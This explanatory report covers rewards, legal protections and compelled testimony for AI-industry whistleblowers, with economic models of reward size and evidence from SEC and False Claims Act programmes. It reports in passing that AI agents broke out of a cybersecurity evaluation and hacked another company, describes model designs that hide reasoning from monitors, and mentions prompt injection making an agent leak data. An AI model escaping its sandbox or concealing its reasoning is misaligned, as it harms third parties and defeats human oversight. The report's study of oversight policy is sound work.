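# Rewards and Compelled Testimony for Exposing Hazardous AI Development

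## Who knows about unsafe AI work, and why do they stay silent?

Companies that build advanced AI systems do most of the work out of public view. They train a model, test it and often use it internally before any customer can try it. Some of this work is hazardous AI development, meaning training, testing or internal use of AI that creates a serious risk to the public, whether or not it is legal. The people most likely to notice the hazard are insiders, meaning current and former employees and contractors with direct knowledge of the work. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower.

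A government can pay for this knowledge or demand it by law, and financial regulators do both. For AI, lawmakers have mostly tried the more modest step of forbidding companies to punish people who speak up.

### What insiders can see

Test results are the clearest example of information that only insiders have. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose routine safety evaluation shows that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company is in a hurry, so it adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, and it misdescribes the results in public. Outsiders see a product launch and a reassuring statement, and only the people who ran the test or read the write-up know that the statement doesn't match the results.

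Events at OpenAI in 2026 came fairly close to this. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked the software company Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account is not first-hand. It comes from *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a congressional letter that relied on The New York Times. But an overruled objection is the kind of fact that leaves no trace outside the company. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024) describes an earlier example, in which OpenAI's leaders rushed safety testing of the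 model GPT-4 Omni to meet a May 2024 release date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Outsiders may learn of a security failure that damages somebody else's computers because the victim may disclose it, but a failure that stays inside a training run or an internal tool has no such victim. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that at least one other incident remained undisclosed for weeks until external investigators found it.

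Employees also know about plans. During the summer of 2026, some OpenAI researchers objected to possible model designs that would reason at greater length while writing down fewer of the steps. Today's reasoning models produce a "chain-of-thought", a written scratchpad that people can read to check what a model is doing, and the researchers feared losing it. Outside testers could not have raised that objection, because there was no product to test.

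Companies sometimes invite outsiders in, but on terms the companies set. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine records of the Hugging Face attack. A letter of 9 September 2026 from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI may have limited that audit. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

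### Rewards, compulsion and bug bounties

A reward, or bounty, is a payment for information about a person's or company's conduct. A government agency usually pays it, often out of the sanction, which is the fine or other monetary penalty imposed on the offender. The best-known scheme, run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), awarded more than $2.2 billion between 2012 and mid-2025. A reward works by offsetting what people stand to lose by speaking, but it also encourages reports that nobody needs. Some will be false reports, whose central claim is untrue by mistake or by intent. Others will be strategic reports, which may be accurate but whose timing, content or target the reporter has chosen for private gain.

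Compelled disclosure covers the documents, answers and reports that a company or person hands over because the law requires it. Some duties are ongoing, such as a rule that developers must report serious incidents. Others start with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. Compelled testimony means the answers a person must give, usually under oath, or face a penalty. A US witness can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. Prosecutors can override the refusal by granting use immunity, a guarantee that they will not use the answers, or evidence derived from them, to prosecute the witness.

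A reward depends on an insider deciding to come forward. An official can subpoena someone who hasn't come forward, and a private confidentiality agreement is no general excuse for ignoring the subpoena, but the official has to know roughly what to ask for and whom to ask.

A bug bounty differs from both because it pays for flaws in a product. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, is an example, though it sounds like a reward for exposing danger. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the flaw must be in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, an attacker must be able to use it to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps that would fix it. For the risks the programme lists, the harmful behaviour must occur in at least half of attempts. Typical subjects are hijacked browser accounts and hidden instructions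 that lead ChatGPT's agent to leak data. The programme excludes general "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its content rules, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some harms, including biological ones.

Under those bug bounty conditions, an employee would not be paid for reporting that executives had overruled a warning, or that an unreleased model had misbehaved during training. The company would also be judging a claim about its own conduct. Companies offer bug bounties to get information they want, but a whistleblower often reveals what the company already knows and would rather keep secret.

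### Why insiders keep quiet

Contracts are the most visible reason insiders stay silent. AI companies ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements when they join, and until 2024 OpenAI also pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. The fullest account is *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an advocacy group that helps AI insiders. The OpenAI agreements permanently barred signers from criticising the company in public and even from mentioning that the agreement existed. More than 500 people may have signed. The secrecy clause kept the agreements hidden, since anyone who knew the terms had either promised not to discuss them or still worked at the company.

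Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years before leaving in April 2024. He refused to sign an exit agreement containing a non-disparagement clause, which put his vested equity, the shares he had already earned, at risk. He said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth; news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. In May, the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI later wrote to former staff that it never had. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release most former employees from it.

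He risked losing $2 million and, by OpenAI's account, did not lose it, though people often say he gave it up. The risk matters more for understanding incentives, because he had to decide before he knew the outcome, and by AIWI's account everyone before him had signed. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day at work.

Equity also keeps employees quiet, even without a special clause. Employees who are dismissed normally lose their unvested shares (those they have yet to earn). An employee who holds a lot of stock loses money if a damaging report lowers the company's value, even if the company doesn't retaliate against the person who made it.

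In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Six signed anonymously, four of them still at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism and not retaliate against staff (by firing, demoting, suing or otherwise harming them) for sharing confidential information about risks. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from going to regulators.

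Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether such agreements could block safety reports. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero because they had published no such protection. These protections are still only company policies. Bullock and Arnold note that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so any developer could write the same terms again. Courts might well refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit discourages even people who would probably win.

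The signatories of the letter also wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. In the hypothetical case of the cyberattack model, Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee who reported the test results to a government agency might have no legal recourse if the company then fired them. This seems to be the central difference from finance, where a trader who sees fraud at least knows that it is illegal.

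An insider may also reasonably doubt that speaking will achieve anything. The employees who warned about monitoring at OpenAI were turned down. Nobody has publicly disclosed any SEC action on the 2024 complaint. Even members of Congress have struggled to get information. In a follow-up letter about the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that its "unwillingness" to provide what he had requested was deeply concerning.

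### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Fear of dismissal became much more concrete on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary White House accord whose commitments for companies included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

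The most detailed chronology is in a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher then at Redwood. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The company also had other reasons to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

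OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings.

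The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think.
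- Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He had written a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and says he gave the outside researcher a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
- Wang said OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email. By her account she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves it unclear what was.

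The outside researcher denies leaking anything to The Information, and the public record doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence for its account, and the disappearing messages hurt both sides. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also erase the record that might have cleared him.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This claim is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, but it is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because staff who can't find out what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak asks for clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors.

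On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted a promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. There is no penalty for ignoring such a letter, but the Democrats' midterm victories may change that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January 2027, those chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

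### What the law offers

No US federal law specifically protects AI insiders. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would be the first. It covers reports of violations of federal law in developing or using AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category is the important one because it doesn't require the whistleblower to name a broken law. *The Future of AI Regulation*, which Smulison wrote for a group that campaigns for the bill, says reports may go to federal regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies, Congress, and people inside the company with authority to investigate. Employees could not sign these rights away. A whistleblower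 who suffered retaliation could claim double back pay and legal fees as compensation for harm, not as a reward for information.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending on 5 November. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress sits in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier AI safety laws, but divided government makes the timing uncertain.

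California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff of frontier developers who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes the high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may have no claim under it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

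In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. "Breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a wider range of dangerous work counts as a breach in Europe than in most of the United States. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach must prove that it acted for another reason. That rule would matter a lot in a dispute like OpenAI's, though it probably offers little protection to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

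| Law | Status, late 2026 | Protects insiders? | Pays for reports? | Compels disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending on 5 November | Yes, including for dangers that break no law | No | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, for safety-risk staff and catastrophic risks or breaches of the act | No | Yes, from developers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | In force | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | No | Yes, from developers |

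It is unclear whether any of these would have saved the three OpenAI researchers' jobs. The federal bill covers internal reports such as their objections to colleagues and executives, if the danger was specific enough. It does not seem to cover conversations with METR or with a researcher at Redwood. Bullock and Arnold observe that the bill leaves out disclosures to the media and watchdog groups, a limit they consider sensible because a broader right might let disgruntled staff pass trade secrets to competitors. SB 53 likewise protects reports to officials and to responsible people within the company. Yet in 2026 the outsiders best able to understand a report about model behaviour mostly worked at nonprofits like METR and Redwood.

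Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules pay for reports, and the federal bill would not either. An AI insider who wants a reward has to rely on a law written for another purpose. The SEC can pay if the company has misled investors. The False Claims Act applies if the company has defrauded the government, and it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. An employee who knows that a model is dangerous cannot get a reward under either law if the company has not deceived investors or the government.

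## How large must a reward be to change an insider's decision?

Suppose a law did pay for reports of hazardous AI development. An employee who knew of some would have to weigh an uncertain payment, and whatever a clear conscience is worth, against the risk of losing a job and a lot of shares. One simple way to write the choice down is that the employee reports if

p·a·S + m > r·L

S is the sanction the offender pays, a is the share of it that goes to the whistleblower, and p is the chance that the report leads to a sanction. Their product is the reward the employee can expect on average. The moral and social value of reporting, m, is the amount of money the employee would give up to have done the right thing, or to have other people think they did. On the right, r is the chance of retaliation and L is the loss it would bring.

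The payment for a successful report, a·S, must therefore be more than (r·L − m)/p. Dividing by p makes rewards expensive. If one report in ten succeeds, it takes ten dollars of reward to offset each dollar of expected loss. Protection against retaliation lowers r and L directly, so a law that cut the expected loss by $1 million would do as much for this employee as another $10 million of reward.

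### Putting values on conscience and loss

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found an apparently moral motive in at least 26. Money may have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. These findings are weak evidence against paying rewards, because only four of the 30 used an official channel that could have paid them, and the sample leaves out everybody who kept quiet, the people a reward is meant to persuade. Presumably their m is smaller than a famous whistleblower's, or their expected loss is larger. Paying might even reduce m, if people who would have reported on principle dislike appearing to do it for money. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this effect as conflicting.

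Between 57% and 67% of the same 30 people suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information). This is a rough estimate of r and probably too high, since dramatic punishment helps make a case famous. It also combines harassment with firing, which costs an AI employee more than any other form of retaliation. Employers unjustly fired 20–30% of the sample.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported pay data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. A loss L of $2 million, roughly what Kokotajlo thought he was risking, is therefore less than four years' pay. Some employees would lose more. A dismissed foreign worker can lose the right to stay in the country, and a star researcher may give up a career worth tens of millions of dollars.

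The formula leaves out a few things, most of which make silence more attractive. Reporting may lower the value of the employee's own shares. The loss can also come at once, while the reward takes years. And most people would not treat a 10% chance of $20 million as equal to $2 million in hand, especially when the $2 million is most of what their family owns. The thresholds below are therefore closer to minimums.

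### How American law sets the payment

The SEC programme is the usual template. Under the U.S. Code, when a case produces sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency must pay 10–30% of the money it collects to whistleblowers who voluntarily gave it original information that led to the case's success. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer, although they must identify themselves to the agency before it pays them. If their employer retaliates, they can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Anonymity reduces r and the right to sue reduces L, so the programme affects both sides of the inequality.

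The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency chooses a percentage. Since December 2020 it has presumed that a whistleblower gets the full 30% if that amounts to $5 million or less and nothing counts against them. Otherwise it considers how significant the information was, how much the person helped, and whether they also used the company's internal reporting system, which can raise the award. In 2025 it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It pays nothing for information submitted after the SEC or certain other authorities have asked the person about the subject, so an insider who waits for a subpoena usually gives up the reward.

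The payments are often smaller than the headlines suggest. The SEC awarded a little over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, an average of about $1.25 million each. One whistleblower who had saved the staff a lot of time received nothing because the agency had collected no money from the offender. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency then turned down all 24 claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) reports that by August total payouts were slightly higher than the year before, but the average award was the smallest yet. An employee who reads such news will reasonably lower their estimate of p·a·S, even though the statutory percentages haven't changed.

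Under the False Claims Act, the insider, called a relator, takes a more active role by bringing the case, known as a "qui tam" suit. The court keeps it sealed for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If the department takes over and wins, the relator gets 15–25% of the proceeds under *31 USC 3730*. If it declines and the relator wins alone, the share is 25–30%, according to *False Claims Act Relator Awards* by the law firm Price Benowitz. The offender owes triple the government's loss, plus penalties. A contractor that cheated the government of $10 million would owe at least $30 million, and the relator could expect $4.5 million to $7.5 million of that if the department took over the case and won.

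Insiders seem to find these terms attractive. They filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, and recoveries in qui tam cases passed $5.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. But relators received about $330 million that year, or 6% of those recoveries, according to the law firm Paul Hastings in *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025*. That is far below the statutory minimum of 15%, though timing may explain some of the gap.

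Congress has tried other percentages. The original Civil War-era act gave relators half of the recovery. According to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*, this led to abuse, Congress ended the guaranteed payment in 1943, and the suits nearly disappeared until Congress restored a share of 15–30% in 1986.

The government can also end a suit it dislikes. On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Brook Jackson's case over the scientific integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that a relator may bring the suit but the government keeps control of the claims. Officials had argued that Jackson's claims lacked merit and conflicted with federal public-health policy. An AI insider whose employer was doing work the government wanted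 done could meet the same objection, and would have to lower p. These suits also face some constitutional doubt. Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Holds That Qui Tam Provisions Of The False Claims Act* describes a ruling of 1 September 2026 that upheld them against one challenge and sent other challenges back to the trial court.

### What is a realistic chance of success?

p appears to differ greatly between the two programmes. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It paid 48 people that year, equivalent to about 0.3% of the remaining 15,000 or so tips. This comparison is crude because awards come years after tips and many tips come from people with no inside knowledge.

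False Claims Act suits succeed much more often. Between 2009 and mid-2020, according to Mondaq's article on public authority, the Justice Department joined about a quarter of them. Around 90% of the suits it joined settled, against about 10% of the rest, so roughly 30% settled overall. These relators had already persuaded a lawyer that the case was worth filing, and they were alleging fraud, which courts have long experience of judging. For an AI insider with good documents but an unfamiliar kind of complaint, the chance of success might be somewhere between that 30% and the lower rate above. The calculations below use 10%, which is a guess.

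### What the economic theory recommends

The formula describes one employee, but a government choosing a reward also wants to deter companies from breaking the law. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who can report a violation, truthfully or falsely.

The employer's side comes down to something simple, though this is a simplification of the model. Call the gain from breaking the law G, the chance that a guilty employer is fined q, and the chance that a false report gets an innocent one fined f. Obeying the law is the better choice only if

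(q − f)·S > G

When the offender's gain is larger relative to the sanction, q must be higher, and a bigger reward raises q by bringing in more true reports. Givati (2017) concludes in *Of Snitches and Riches* that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones, because they usually carry smaller sanctions. The reward should also rise with the whistleblower's personal loss. In his example, a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than an older one about to retire from a car manufacturer, because the younger one has more future employment at risk. He notes that the factors the SEC and the US tax authority use to set reward percentages include neither this loss nor the offender's gain.

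Givati finds that the best reward rises with the personal harm a whistleblower faces, but only up to a point. When that harm is very high, it is better to offer nothing and tolerate the violation, because whistleblowers' suffering also counts as a harm to society. Similarly, a moderate risk of false reports calls for a larger reward to restore deterrence, but past some point the reward needed would mostly attract false reports, and the best amount drops to zero. Beri and Baker cite only the finding that rewards should rise with personal harm. They argue that AI companies gain a lot from cutting corners and that AI whistleblowers give up a lot, so an AI programme should pay more than 10–30% unless the sanctions are large enough to make up the difference. That seems right to me for ordinary violations, and the case for offering nothing looks even weaker if the violation could kill many people.

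A reward must also be smaller than the fine. Beri and Baker point out that if a $5 million reward came with a $1 million fine, an employee and a manager could break the law together, report it, pay the fine and split the remaining $4 million. Setting the reward at less than 100% of the fine rules this out, but it also means the company can always afford to offer an insider more to stay silent than the government offers for reporting. An open bribe would be risky, but a generous grant of unvested shares is normal and has much the same effect.

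Large rewards can backfire well before they reach that ceiling. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who finds a safety flaw decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. The manager shares the information when rewards are moderate but withholds it when they are very large, so fewer problems come to light. In another model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), employees bypass internal channels once the outside reward is high enough. Both results are theoretical, but the first is a real concern for AI companies because they can easily restrict who sees a test result. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo add in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that when severe retaliation makes larger rewards necessary,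 penalties for fraudulent reports should also be tougher.

### The numbers for an AI company

California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million. Neither law pays whistleblowers, so the estimates that follow are hypothetical and show what an insider would receive if each law paid an SEC-style share of the penalty.

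If p is 0.1, L is $2 million and r is 0.6, in line with the retaliation that Beri and Baker found, the expected loss is $1.2 million. The value of m is zero for now, to isolate the effect of money.

| Sanction | Share paid | Reward if the report succeeds | Expected reward | More than $1.2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 maximum for one violation) | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | No |
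| $1 million | 30% | $300,000 | $30,000 | No |
| $60 million (a tenth of the AI Act maximum) | 10% | $6 million | $600,000 | No |
| $60 million | 30% | $18 million | $1.8 million | Yes |
| $600 million (AI Act maximum) | 10% | $60 million | $6 million | Yes |
| $600 million | 30% | $180 million | $18 million | Yes |

A share of the Californian penalty would hardly affect an insider's decision. Even a 30% share would persuade only an insider who put the chance of losing the $2 million below 1.5%, or who was already almost willing to report for reasons of conscience. Paying out the entire penalty would raise the expected reward to only $100,000. Even if r, the chance of losing the $2 million, is only 0.25, which is closer to the rate of unjust firing, the expected loss is still $500,000.

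The European maximum would cover a guaranteed loss of $2 million several times over. But regulators rarely start at the maximum, and the middle rows show how much depends on the fine they impose. With these values of p, r and L, the sanction has to exceed $40 million to cover that loss at a 30% share, or $120 million at 10%.

Persuading the insider is also easier than deterring the company. If skipping a safety precaution were worth $300 million, the company would have a financial reason to comply only if it expected at least a 50% chance of the full $600 million fine, even with no risk of false reports. Under a $1 million cap on fines, a company that gains more than $1 million from a violation profits even if it is certain to be caught. No reward could make the fine a deterrent in that case, but reports could still be useful because officials might step in before anyone was hurt.

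If California copied the SEC's rules, a whistleblower who exposed a single violation would earn nothing, because the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million and California's maximum penalty per violation is exactly $1 million. A case with two or more violations could exceed the threshold, but an employee deciding whether to report one dangerous test can hardly count on that. A state that wanted to pay rewards from capped penalties would have to lower or drop the threshold.

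### Danger that breaks no law

A percentage reward pays nothing when the work is dangerous but legal, because S is then zero. Raising a from 10% to 30%, or even to 90%, makes no difference. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting reports of danger regardless of how the danger arises. That protection would reduce r and L, but it would not fund a reward.

The gap is narrower in Europe because more kinds of dangerous work count as a breach there. In most of the United States, a percentage scheme could offer nothing to the insiders with the most alarming information.

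The obvious alternative is a flat prize, a fixed sum from a public or private fund for information about a serious hazard, whether or not anybody pays a fine. Existing schemes only partly resemble this. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) describes a discretionary model in which a regulator can pay even if the information does not lead to a successful prosecution, though most countries that reward whistleblowers for reporting private-sector economic crime have chosen other designs. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Theo Nyreröd Busting the Myths of Whistleblower Rewards*, the UK tax authority pays for the value of evidence, counting losses prevented and investigators' time saved as well as tax recovered. A prevented tax loss can be estimated in pounds, but nobody has a comparable figure for a disaster that a model might have caused.

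For the insider, a prize F replaces a·S, and p becomes the chance that the fund accepts the report. With the same expected loss of $1.2 million, F must exceed $12 million if the fund accepts one report in ten, but only $2.4 million if it accepts half. Clear rules about what qualifies can therefore greatly reduce the prize needed, but they are hard to write. A court in a fraud case decides whether the company broke a known rule, while a prize panel would have to decide whether a model that has harmed no one is a serious hazard, a question on which specialists disagree. The OpenAI researchers who objected to model designs that put less of the reasoning in writing may have been right, but a panel would have had to decide that before anyone could test the finished product.

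The fund could reduce the guesswork by paying for facts, such as a failed safety test that executives hid from the public. Its staff would still need the technical knowledge to judge which facts were serious enough to reward, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies concerned or their competitors.

Prizes also lose the safeguard against collusion. With no sanction, any prize is larger than the fine, so a researcher could run a reckless experiment to collect the prize for reporting it. The fund would have to refuse or reduce payments to people who helped create the danger, as the SEC does with culpable whistleblowers, without excluding the many honest insiders who worked on the project before they understood the risk.

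A private fund also cannot order a company to hand over records, so it has to rely on what the insider brings, which may break a confidentiality agreement. A private prize panel is outside the channels that SB 53 protects, so an employee who went to one could face a higher r than one who went to the state, and would need a larger prize to compensate.

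## Do rewards bring in more true reports?

By the arithmetic above, a large enough reward should bring forward some insiders who would otherwise keep quiet. This is hard to check against real cases because researchers can count the people who reported wrongdoing but not those who knew and said nothing. The most useful field studies get around this by comparing places where whistleblowers could earn a reward, or a bigger one, with places where they couldn't. Nearly all of this work is about fraud in the United States.

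### Fraud with and without a reward

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small companies, dismissed cases and small settlements, which often mean a suit had little merit. For each remaining fraud, they read about 800 news articles to find out who exposed it first. They credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. In 64 cases, the problem came out through the company's own governance, often after a change of management. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

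The government pays for much of American healthcare, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often earn a reward through a qui tam suit. Few other industries offer that chance. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample but only 14% of the frauds in other industries. Three whistleblowers had already collected rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. By contrast, Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, took his information to a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and earned only a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

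Dyck and colleagues tested three other explanations for the healthcare gap. One was that rewards had simply attracted weak claims, but healthcare had a lower proportion of frivolous shareholder suits. Another was that staff in regulated industries were more sensitive to wrongdoing, but other regulated industries didn't show the same pattern. The third was that more staff can see what executives are doing in companies with fewer layers of management. Those companies did have more employee whistleblowers, but allowing for this left the gap intact.

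The main weakness is that the study has only 27 employee whistleblowers. Of these, 17 gave their names, and only five of those 17 had brought a qui tam suit. The 41% is also a share of exposed frauds. If journalists and short sellers are worse at spotting fraud in hospitals than in other businesses, employees' share would be higher in healthcare even with no extra reports from employees.

Three federal appeals court rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, created something closer to an experiment by making False Claims Act suits more lucrative in the parts of the country those courts cover. The 2002 ruling, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used 5,138 whistleblower suits filed between 1994 and 2012 to compare the affected districts with the rest, before and after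 each ruling. The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The number filed elsewhere did not fall, so whistleblowers were not just moving their cases to more generous courts.

The additional suits seem to have had some merit. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit in the affected districts, although it could have dismissed bad ones quickly. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%.

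This is the best evidence that more money brings in more reports, but the effect is small. The average court received fewer than three such suits a year, so a 6.9% increase is roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years. A small effect may be all we should expect, because the rulings only improved a reward that was already generous. We can't tell from them what happens when a government introduces a reward where none existed.

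The evidence on quality is also weaker than the evidence on numbers. The 1994 ruling limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined. This would make settlements easier even if the claims were no stronger. Dey and colleagues say it may also have led the department to join more cases to prevent collusive deals. Some of the apparent improvement in quality may therefore come from the ruling. The data also exclude about 2,500 suits from the period that were still under seal.

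Dey and colleagues also tested the worry that employees will skip internal channels to seek a payment. In the 1,335 employee suits for which they could obtain court documents, about half of the whistleblowers had complained internally first, and that proportion did not fall after the rulings. But the documents don't cover complaints that a company resolved before anyone sued, so the number of those may have fallen.

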